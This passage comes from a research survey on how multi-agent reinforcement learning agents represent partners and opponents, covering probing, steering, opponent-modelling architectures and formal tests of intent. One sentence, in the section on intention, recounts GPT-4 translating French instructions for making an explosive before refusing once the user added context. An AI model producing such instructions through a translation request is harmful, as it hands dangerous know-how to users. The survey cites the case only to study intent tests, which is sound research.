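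Cao then scaled each of the probe's three directions to the size of the hidden state and added it during a live episode. The agent's long-run behaviour didn't change. Its action probabilities shifted slightly at the moment of injection, as they would after almost any change to the activations. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35. This is weak evidence, because even if all three directions were no better than random, at least one would beat a single random vector three times out of four.

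Cao thinks the most likely explanation is that the probe finds the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor, while the policy may read the same information from other directions, spread thinly over many activations. This is plausible because the hidden state has 2,016 numbers and passes through nonlinear gates before the final layers. A corridor is also less directly tied to any single action than the next step onto a Sokoban square is.

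Work on other networks shows that a failed intervention can be inconclusive. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a readout of the activations predicted how committed an agent was to its action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but steering produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random steering. The paper concludes that these interventions couldn't reliably control the representation, and warns against inferring that the representation has no causal role.

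A simpler explanation for the three-corridor result is that the policy didn't use its partner's destination. Each agent must reach its assigned goal wherever its partner is heading. The partner's corridor matters only when a collision is possible, and the agent may be able to avoid one by watching its partner's position. Even an agent with an excellent model of its partner should therefore keep the same destination after the injection, though it might pause on the way. Both explanations predict no long-run change.

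The injection may also have been too weak or too brief. Cao reports only one strength, whereas some Sokoban agents needed stronger interventions. If the injection lasted for a single step, the agent could have corrected it when it next observed its partner. Bush and colleagues repeated their changes for many steps, and nothing on the Sokoban board conflicted with them.

A better test would use a moment when both agents are about to reach the same bottleneck, where the ego agent should wait if its partner is coming through. The researcher would prepare two episodes that reach this arrangement with the partner heading for different corridors, then copy the whole hidden state from one episode to the other. If the ego agent's behaviour changes, it uses something in its memory that the probe's direction missed, which would favour the geometric explanation. Otherwise, the simpler explanation becomes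 more likely.

Cao also identifies the shared weights as a serious confound, because the decoded intent may come from the shared network and not from inference from observation. Sharing weights doesn't by itself reveal the partner's goal, since each agent has its own observations and hidden state, and the score at step zero is consistent with this. But the partner does move exactly as the ego agent would with the same goal, so the network could reuse features it learned for its own movement. This might fail with any other kind of partner, which could be tested by applying the same probe to games with a separately trained partner.

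Attempts at harder tasks were less informative. On ordinary Sokoban levels, one of the two agents solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner. Cao then tried existing agents for Overcooked, whose networks compress the kitchen into 64 numbers with no separate place for each square. Adding the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the post reports no random control. Even with a control, the drop would be weak evidence about partner modelling, because a dish is not a fact about the partner.

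### The opponent's reply in a chess network

Considering another player's moves is much more useful in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the engine's usual search. The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second.

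For activation patching, they altered the board slightly so that the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered board to the original. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

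One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network uses a representation of its own later move when choosing its current one.

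Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing it doesn't make the first move worse. If the second explanation is right, the result would be the same even for a network that considers the reply carefully. Taking away the opponent's best defence should make an attacking move look better, but the experiment measured how far the move's odds fell. Copying activations from a board on which the opponent has a stronger reply would be a fairer test, because it should lower those odds.

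*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and to puzzles with two good lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the other, which suggests that it compares them. Probes also found information about the second and fourth moves, which are the opponent's. But when these moves landed on squares not shared with other moves in the line, patching those squares had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles. Cruz notes that the network may use the information indirectly, in ways that patching misses.

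A plan for one's own third move depends on the opponent's second move, so the network must take some account of that reply, but this is not a model of a particular opponent. The puzzles have a single best line for both sides, and the network learned from games between strong copies of the engine, so the opponent nearly always does what it should do. The version that Jenner and colleagues and Cruz studied also sees only the current board, so it could at most represent what opponents usually do, which is the second of the five grades.

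Suppose a trap wins if the opponent takes the bait and loses otherwise, while a safe move draws. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the trap is worth −1 against best play and 0.6 against opponents who take the bait 80% of the time. Researchers could train one copy of the network against such opponents and another against strong ones. If the first copy represents the reply that takes the bait, and changing that representation makes it stop playing the trap, it uses a forecast of its usual opponents. The existing puzzles can't distinguish such a forecast from a representation of best play.

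Another follow-up shows that a representation may be causally active without determining the action. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism worked much as usual in these puzzles, and cutting its main connection still lowered the odds of the right move, but later layers shifted the choice towards safer play. Steering against this shift recovered the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles, and it clearly outperformed steering in random directions on a general set of puzzles.

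Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the correct move and the position after the wrong move it had chosen. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's value output gave the 
position after the correct move a higher chance of winning. Experimenters could therefore miss what the network had computed if they recorded only its move, or predict the wrong move if they recorded only its value output.

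### Changing a represented goal

No published study appears to have altered a reinforcement learning agent's representation of a partner's goal and then measured whether the agent's value estimate and action both changed as predicted. Jeon and colleagues came close in a driving experiment, but they edited the car's representation of another vehicle's position, not its goal, and did not measure the car's value estimate. Poupart and colleagues proposed steering for multi-agent systems, for example to distribute goals better among agents, but this would change the agents' own goals, not their estimates of each other's goals.

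Research on language models is further along. *CoSToM* (2026) takes activations from a model that has read a dialogue and inserts them into a second copy, which then answers a question about a speaker's belief, desire or intention. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) finds directions that separate a character's beliefs in a model that processes video and text, then uses them to intervene on the network. Neither study tests a value function, because these models answer questions about characters rather than choose actions for a reward that depends on them.

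The missing experiment needs an agent whose policy and value outputs both depend on the edited activations. Many actor-critic agents use separate networks for policy and value, so changing the actor's hidden state can't affect the critic. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a more suitable design, in which a separate representation of the teammate feeds both the actor and the critic. The proposal is conceptual and reports no trained agent.

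The researcher could apply the push towards "helpful" to such an agent at the locked door and record both its action and its value estimate. If only the action changes, the push may have acted directly on the agent's plan. A change in the value estimate alone may mean that a later layer overrode the push, as in the chess puzzles.

The researcher could then let the agent see its partner behave unhelpfully. If this evidence lowers p as much as the edit raised it, p and the value of waiting should both return to 0.5, and the agent should fetch the spare key. This would show that the agent combines the edited estimate with new evidence, which a fixed push towards waiting would not explain.

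## Agents built with a model of others

For most of the agents discussed so far, nobody knows in advance whether the network contains a model of other agents. Some researchers build one in by adding a component that tracks another agent's behaviour and feeds the result into the values or the policy. These agents can serve as reference cases for studying how a known model affects an agent's values and behaviour, and for checking whether the usual reading methods would detect it.

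### Experts weighted by the opponent's record

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early agent of this kind, the deep reinforcement opponent network (DRON). In one version, several small networks called experts each estimate the action values from the state of the game. A gating network, which receives only features of the opponent, decides how much weight each expert gets:

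Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(o) Qᵢ(s, a)

Here o stands for the opponent's features, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The formula only loosely resembles the identity that averages joint values over the opponent's possible actions, because the gate doesn't receive the state and so can't predict an opponent's move in a particular position. The gate is better suited to distinguishing kinds of opponent.

The first test was a soccer game on a 6 by 9 grid, against a hand-written opponent that chose an offensive or defensive mode at random for each game. The opponent's features included how often it had made each kind of move, such as approaching the agent. He and colleagues compared DRON with an ordinary deep Q-network and with networks trained against only one mode. They also tested a simpler DRON, which has no gate and feeds the opponent's features into a single Q-network along with the state. The table gives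 average rewards:

| Opponent's mode | Trained on this mode only | Ordinary Q-network | DRON without a gate | DRON with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.897 | 0.811 | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| Defensive | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.486 |

DRON's advantage came entirely from games against the offensive opponent. The version without a gate did just as well, so the benefit probably came from the information about the opponent and not from the experts.

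The second test was quiz bowl, in which two players hear a question and the first to buzz may answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. DRON received each human opponent's average buzzing position, error rate and number of questions answered. Against players who usually waited until the last quarter of the question, the ordinary network lost an average of 1.01 points per question, while DRON with experts gained 0.56. In one published example, DRON played the same question against different opponents and almost always buzzed just before they did. This resembles an experiment that changes only the other agent, but it is a single example.

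He and colleagues say that each expert captures one type of opponent strategy, but they don't report the gate's weights for different types of opponent. The indirect evidence for this is weak. In soccer, using two, three or four experts made no significant difference, and neither did training the gated network to predict the opponent's mode. He and colleagues suggest that the mode labels may not match the distinctions the gate had learned from the values.

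Even published weights could be misleading. Suppose waiting is worth 0.8 against cautious players and 0.2 against aggressive ones. One network could have experts with these two values and a gate that switches almost completely between them. Another could have experts that value waiting at 1 and 0, and a gate that weights them 0.8 and 0.2 against cautious players and 0.2 and 0.8 against aggressive ones. Both networks produce nearly the same values, but the second network's weight of 0.8 isn't an 80% probability that the opponent is cautious.

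### A predicted response inside the Q-function

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, put a prediction of the opponent's response directly into the value. Their agent uses a recurrent network to summarise the opponent's past behaviour in a variable z. A second network, γ, predicts how the opponent would respond to each action aᵢ that the agent might take. The augmented value is:

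Q⁺(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) = Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + α Q(s, γ(aᵢ, s, z), aᵢ)

The second term estimates how well the opponent would do by making the predicted response to aᵢ, using the agent's own Q-function as if the agent were in the opponent's place. The constant α sets the term's weight. Subtracting the term instead of adding it gives a second Q-function, which trains a hostile policy.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prediction may matter little. In the version that Morri and colleagues use, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the model predicts that the opponent will cooperate with probability p when the agent cooperates and q when it defects, the added term is α(4 − p) for cooperating and α(1 − q) for defecting. The difference is α(3 − p + q), which is at least 2α. Defecting raises the agent's own payoff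 by only 1, so for any α above 0.5 the agent cooperates whatever the model predicts. In repeated games, the values include later rounds, and the prediction could matter more.

This indifference also makes the agent easy to exploit. In the repeated game, the purely cooperative version earned 0.7 against an agent trained with PPO, which earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore let their agent switch to the hostile policy when its own values indicate that the opponent is defecting:

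Shortfall = Σ π⁺(b | s) Q⁺(s, aᵢ, b) − Q⁺(s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

The sum is the value the agent would expect if the opponent followed the agent's own cooperative policy π⁺, and the last term is the value given the opponent's actual action. When the accumulated shortfall passes a threshold, the agent becomes hostile for a fixed number of steps. In the one-round example, the shortfall is 0 if both cooperate and 3 if the opponent defects. The predicted response doesn't depend on aⱼ, so it contributes equally to both parts of the formula and cancels out. Once the cooperative policy is trained, the opponent model therefore doesn't directly affect when the agent retaliates.

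With switching, the agent and its PPO opponent reached a combined reward of 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO agents. The main experiments compare the method with other algorithms, including the one it extends, but not with a version of itself in which only the predictions are scrambled. The results are good evidence that the whole method promotes cooperation, but not that accurate predictions are responsible.

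The augmented values would also mislead anyone who read them as the agent's expected return. With α = 1 and an opponent expected to cooperate, mutual cooperation has an augmented value of 6, although the agent receives only 3.

### Anticipating the other agent's learning

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) put the model of the other agent into the training rule. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase its expected return, V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that the other agent is about to take to improve its own return. That step depends partly on θ₁, so the LOLA learner can steer it. With step sizes β and η, the update is:

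Δθ₁ = β [ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ ]

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary update. The second multiplies the effect of the other agent's policy on the learner's return by the effect of the learner's policy on the other agent's next step.

Suppose one parameter controls how strictly the first agent punishes defection, and another controls how often the second agent cooperates. Stricter punishment currently lowers the first agent's return at a rate of 0.05, so an ordinary learner would punish less. But the second agent's cooperation raises the first agent's return at a rate of 2, and stricter punishment strengthens the second agent's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 0.5. With η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The total is −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05, so a learner that includes the extra term would punish more.

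Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, LOLA agents paired with each other lost an average of 1.06 each per round, while paired ordinary learners lost 1.98 each. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

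Each trained policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. It contains no forecast for a probe to find, since the forecast existed only during training, when each agent had access to the other's parameters. The training rule reaches the highest of the five grades of modelling because it represents another agent's learning, but the trained policy reaches only the lowest. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) called LOLA "a small step towards agents that model other minds", which describes the training rule better than the trained policy.

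LOLA also worked with recurrent networks in the Coin Game. An agent gains a point for picking up any coin, but picking up one of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose two points. LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. The LOLA figure fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour.

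Reciprocity can also arise when the training rule includes no model of the opponent. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, two ordinary Q-learners that start by always defecting can learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov. A Pavlov player cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The proof assumes self-play.

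### Learning to cooperate from varied co-players

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced cooperation by varying the agents' opponents. Their agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, half of them against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, like those of a LOLA policy. The agents had to work out who their opponent was from the moves alone.

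Weis and colleagues tested two kinds of learner, both with recurrent networks, and both learned to cooperate. One, predictive policy improvement (PPI), learns to predict upcoming actions, observations and rewards, including the co-player's moves. It estimates the value of each action by simulating 15 rounds ahead. The other, an actor-critic method called A2C, has no component for predicting the co-player.

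Weis and colleagues explain this with separate experiments. Agents trained only against the simple opponents learned to adapt to each one within a game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which one player induces the other to cooperate while keeping a larger share of the reward. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive agent learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This last stage was less stable for A2C, and some runs returned to defection.

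In one ablation, the researchers told the agents whom they were facing by providing the simple opponents' probabilities and labeling the learning agents. In another, they removed the simple opponents. Both changes led to mutual defection, even though the first gave the agents more information about their opponents. Weis and colleagues attribute the first result to the agents no longer needing to adapt within a game, which leaves nothing for an extorting agent to exploit. The second result is harder to interpret for PPI because the researchers also replaced its initial training data with random moves.

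These tests measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the A2C agents had learned a model of their co-players. The Overcooked experiments suggest that recurrent agents can learn one without a dedicated component. Cooperation and retaliation therefore don't show whether an agent has a dedicated opponent model. PPI has a component that predicts the co-player, A2C and the Q-learners have none, and LOLA uses its model of the co-player only during training.

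Comparing different histories that end in the same outcome would be more informative. Suppose both players have just cooperated in each of two games, but the opponent in one game retaliated against an earlier defection while the opponent in the other kept cooperating. A LOLA policy with five probabilities must treat these opponents identically. An agent that estimates how each opponent responds should defect against the one that never retaliates.

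### The missing calibration experiment

No published study seems to have measured how often value readings or probes give the right answer on matched agents with and without a built-in model of others. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its successor to DRON combines four encoders, trained to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the ego agent's own future rewards. A linear probe on the combined output identified which familiar opponent the agent faced more accurately than a probe on an untrained encoder did. A probe on the reward encoder alone also outperformed the untrained one, so a network trained to predict its own rewards can learn to distinguish between opponents.

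The researchers knew where the opponent model was, and their control was an untrained encoder rather than a trained agent without an opponent model. The study therefore doesn't show how often a probe would wrongly detect a model in a trained agent that has none. That rate is needed to interpret results like those in *IRumAI* (2026), where a linear probe on a rummy-playing agent predicted the opponent's hidden cards with an AUROC of 74.4%, 3.4 percentage points better than simple card counting. The paper suggests that the network had learned from the cards its opponent took and discarded. Without a calibration, it is unclear how often an agent that doesn't use such information would produce the same margin.

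In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht trained two agents close to the required pair. One had an encoder trained to reconstruct another agent's observations and actions, while the other had an ordinary recurrent network. The first earned higher returns, but the researchers examined only its internal representations.

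Those representations illustrate a built-in model at work. In one task, the agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. In one episode, the readout favoured blue at step 7, and the agent headed for the blue landmark. After the agent and its partner exchanged more messages, the readout switched to red, the correct colour, and the agent changed course.

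A calibration experiment could use the locked-door task, where the agent should wait for a helpful partner but fetch the spare key if its partner is unhelpful. One team would train three groups of agents with the same architecture and number of parameters:

| Group | What the partner module learns from | What later layers receive | Has a model it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The current partner's behaviour | The module's output | Yes |
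| Disconnected | The current partner's behaviour | A constant | No |
| Scrambled | The behaviour of a randomly chosen other partner | The module's output | No |

The partner module must be the only part of the network with memory, because otherwise agents in the last two groups could develop a model elsewhere. The builders would also check that swapping the module's output between partners changes the working agents' choices, since an agent can have a module without using it.

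A second team would then receive the unlabeled networks, with their units in random order. It would test each method separately, using decision rules fixed in advance on other agents. A probe should detect partner information in both the working and disconnected groups, while an intervention should affect only the working group. A value trace from ordinary play might look similar in all three groups, since any accurate value estimate rises when the partner approaches with the key.

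*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) draws a related distinction in language models by asking them to estimate an opponent's strategy and predict its next action, as well as choose a move. In the calibration, the second team should also record separately whether an agent has the information and whether it uses that information.

Suppose there are 40 working agents and 20 in each of the other groups. A probe might detect a model in 36 of the 40 working agents and 20 of the 40 others, while an intervention might detect one in 24 working agents and 2 others. A positive result would then multiply the odds that an agent has a model by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, for the probe and by 0.6/0.05, or 12, for the intervention. But the probe would be better at ruling a model out, because its negative result would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, compared with 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, for the intervention.

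These rates would be imprecise even with 80 separately trained agents. Two false positives out of 40 give an estimated rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. Recording more games from the same agents would not narrow this interval, because the rate is a proportion of trained networks.

The methods would probably also miss more models in ordinary agents, where the relevant information may be spread over many activations. To estimate how many, the first team could train ordinary recurrent networks to imitate the working agents, and keep only those that choose differently after seeing different partners, even when the room looks the same. Such a network must store information about its partner in memory and use it, so the second team could measure how often each method fails to find a model that has no separate module.

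## From prediction to intent

A method that passed the calibration test could show that an agent has information about its partner and uses it. Descriptions of such agents often also use the word "intent", for two different claims. The first is that the ego agent attributes a goal to another agent, as when a pursuer treats its prey as trying to reach a gap in a fence. The second is that the ego agent has an intention of its own, such as blocking the gap or misleading the prey. Here an observer makes the attribution.

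Neither claim implies the other. A goalkeeper intends to block the ball without supposing the ball has a goal of its own, and a robot may work out where a pedestrian is heading only to plan its own route. Matiisen and colleagues' landmark probes tested the first claim, whereas a researcher who concludes from a value trace that a predator "set a trap" is making the second.

### A cornered prey

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues trained simulated predators to catch a prey in a square arena. The predators accelerated at 80% of the prey's rate, so a single predator rarely succeeded. When two predators shared the reward for a catch, they took different roles. One chased the prey, and a map of where it spent its time correlated at 0.65 with the prey's map. The other, which the researchers call a blocker, stayed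 mostly in certain areas, and its map correlated at 0.01 with the prey's. The predators' state values were higher when a catch was likely.

A simplified version shows how little such a value reveals about intent. Suppose a predator catches a cornered prey 80% of the time and a prey in the open 30% of the time. A catch is worth 1, and there is no discounting. The predator swings wide, the prey ends up in a corner, and the predator's value rises from 0.6 to 0.8. At least three histories fit this trace:

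- **Plan:** The predator expected that swinging wide would corner the prey 60% of the time, which makes the move worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.
- **Habit:** Swinging wide from this position earned an average of 0.6 in training, so the predator does it without forecasting anything.
- **Luck:** The prey runs into the corner 60% of the time whatever the predator does.

A state value estimates what will follow from the present state and does not record why that state came about. A network without memory would give the same value of 0.8 if an experimenter had put the predator next to a cornered prey. The jump to 0.8 is in fact slight evidence against a confident plan, because if the predator had been certain that its move would corner the prey, an accurate value would already have been 0.8 when it set out.

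The value doesn't show that the predator attributes a goal to the prey either, because a ball that had rolled into the corner could be just as easy to catch. Tsutsui and colleagues' predators were independent learners with no memory of the prey's earlier behaviour. Their hidden layers seemed to represent the distances between predators and prey, and hand-written rules based on distance produced similar hunts. This similarity supports the paper's conclusion that collaborative hunting doesn't necessarily require sophisticated cognition, though it doesn't prove that the trained networks used the same rules.

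### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's intentions by its reasons for choosing an action. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, because Bob would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

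For the predator with a plan, swinging wide is worth 0.6. Suppose that running straight at the prey would leave the prey in the open, which is worth 0.3. If running straight were guaranteed to corner the prey whenever swinging wide would have, it would also be worth 0.6, so the predator intended to corner the prey. Suppose swinging wide also scatters some birds. If running straight were guaranteed to scatter them too, but not to corner the prey, it would still be worth only 0.3, so the predator didn't intend to scatter the birds.

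The lucky predator might swing wide for a different reason, such as mud that lowers the value of the direct route from 0.6 to 0.5. It believes the prey will take the same route either way, so guaranteeing the same outcome for the prey still leaves running straight worth only 0.5. This predator intended to avoid the mud. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence.

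The definition depends on the agent's beliefs, as another of their examples shows. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

This makes it hard to establish intent from values. To apply the definition, a researcher needs to know what the predator expects the prey to do after each possible move, but value readings were meant to supply that information. Swinging wide has a value of 0.6 in all three histories, and because of value ambiguity, even the full set of action values may fit several forecasts. A belief map could distinguish the plan from luck. In the lucky case, it would show the prey in the corner 60% of the time after either move, while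 in the planned case it would show this only after swinging wide. However, it might not distinguish the plan from the habit.

Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based on behaviour. A researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The two definitions agree if the agent always responds optimally to such changes and switches policy only for a strictly better result. To test the predator, a researcher could pen the prey in the corner before the hunt begins. A predator that had swung wide to corner the prey should now take the quicker, direct route, while one acting from habit would still swing wide.

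Ward and colleagues apply this test to agents from earlier studies of CoinRun. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent had trained with coins in many places and went for the coin wherever it was, so by their test it intended to get the coin. This version of the test is only approximate, because moving a coin closer makes it easier to reach but doesn't quite guarantee that the agent will get it.

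Behaviour can also change for reasons other than intent. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A similar problem could arise with the predators. When people controlled the prey, lone predators sometimes behaved oddly, for example by staying in one place. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that this happened because the situations were unfamiliar. If a predator stopped swinging wide because a penned prey confused it, the test would wrongly count this as evidence of intent. The researcher should therefore check that the predator takes the direct route,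 not just that it stops swinging wide.

### Blocking and misleading

Ward and colleagues also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility, in the agent's own model of the world. For blocking, the path could be that swinging wide corners the prey, which leads to a catch. The predator needs to expect the prey to end up in the corner, but it doesn't have to attribute any goal to the prey.

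A predator can intend to block with only a forecast of how prey usually move, but intending to mislead requires the highest of the five grades of modelling, which covers beliefs. Suppose the predator feints to the left, and the prey wrongly concludes that the left side is closed and turns right into an ambush. If the predator's model predicts the turn directly from the feint, the predator intended the turn. It can have intended to mislead the prey only if its model also includes the prey's false belief.

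The same condition rules out some interpretations of teamwork. Tsutsui and colleagues saw predators occasionally block the prey's escape even when only the predator that made the catch was rewarded. If a predator's utility is only its own reward, its partner's catch adds nothing to it, so the predator can't have intended to help its partner, though it may have intended to catch the prey itself.

### Agency and the intention quotient

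Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how far an agent's behaviour is consistent with trying to bring about an outcome. They first calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of the outcome that any policy under consideration could achieve from the current state. The gap between them is the agent's agency, and the intention quotient is the position of the agent's actual policy within that gap:

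Agency = P(best) − P(worst)

Intention quotient = (P(actual) − P(worst)) / (P(best) − P(worst))

"Best" means best at bringing about the outcome, even if the outcome is a crash. Suppose the best policy for catching the prey succeeds with probability 0.8, the worst with 0.2 and the predator's own policy with 0.7. The predator's agency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 0.83. This is fairly strong evidence that the predator is acting to catch the prey.

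If the best policy gives 0.52 and the worst 0.50, agency is only 0.02. A policy that gives 0.517 has a quotient of 0.85, but this is almost no evidence either way, because the predator can do little to change the probability. An error of 0.01 in the estimated probability would also shift the quotient by 0.5.

To combine several states, the method averages their quotients, weighting each by its agency. If the predator had a quotient of 0.83 in the first state and 0 in the second, the weighted average would be about 0.81, because the second state would have little effect. The average agency would be 0.31. In their experiment, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an average agency of at least 0.5 to draw a conclusion. They then treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it.

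In the experiment, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. In the original collision, the car's quotient was 0.73 but its agency was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The researchers then generated similar collisions with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour, and compared three drivers. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, explains that he designed a hostile driver that hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian, and a cautious one.

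| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

These results match the designs, though Cano Córdoba notes that a fuller validation would compare them with people's judgements. The printed definition of a collision seems to contain a mistake, presumably an "or" that should be "and". It counts any state in which the car and pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road or across it, which would include a car driving past someone on the pavement.

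The procedure also adds scenarios until it reaches a conclusion or a set limit. For a borderline driver, checking the result repeatedly makes the result more likely to cross a threshold by chance. Fixing the number of scenarios in advance would avoid this.

A more basic limitation is that the quotient can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. If burning down the garage is also the surest way to destroy Alice's car, Bob has a quotient of 1 for both the insurance payment and the destruction of the car. It also can't distinguish a plan from a habit that works equally well. It is better at detecting luck, because a predator that gains from events it can't influence has low agency.

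The thesis adds a measure of commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is possible but not almost certain. This would distinguish a predator that keeps working to close off the prey's escape from one that happens to make a single useful move, but an agent acting from a reliable habit could also meet the definition.

### The assumed behaviour of the other agent

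All three probabilities depend on what the analyst assumes the other agent will do. Suppose a predator can guard the left or right gap in a fence. It catches the prey 90% of the time if it guards the gap the prey runs for, and 10% of the time otherwise. If the analyst assumes the prey runs left with probability 0.7, guarding the left gap gives a success rate of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and guarding the right gap gives 0.34. A predator that guards the left gap therefore has an agency of 0.32 and a quotient of 1.

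If the analyst assumes that the prey runs left with probability 0.3, the same predator has a quotient of 0, as if it were trying to let the prey escape. If the analyst assumes that both directions are equally likely, the predator has no agency. The calculation doesn't include the predator's own forecast. A predator that wrongly expects the prey to run left will therefore get a quotient of 0 from an analyst who knows better, even though it is trying to catch the prey.

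In the car experiment, the assumption about the pedestrian is a single number, the "hesitancy factor". Despite the name, a higher factor means less hesitation. A pedestrian with a factor of 0 never steps within reach of the car, and one with a factor of 1 ignores it. The original collision used 0.5, and the variations ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. According to the thesis, raising this factor helped produce scenarios with high agency. The assumption therefore affected whether there was enough evidence to judge the driver.

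Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks information about the agent's beliefs, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intent. If an intervention had established which forecast of the other agent's behaviour the ego agent uses, a researcher could calculate the quotient twice, once with the other agent's true behaviour to show how effective the policy is, and once with the ego agent's forecast to show how well the policy would serve the outcome if that forecast were correct. Evidence about how the ego agent models others would then directly inform the judgement about its intent.

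The method treats other agents as part of the environment, which works if their policies are fixed. But prey that adapts to the predator would behave differently against the predator's best policy than against its worst. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates the problem with two mice competing for cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is less of a problem in a game with few decisions.

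### Predictive and mechanistic standards

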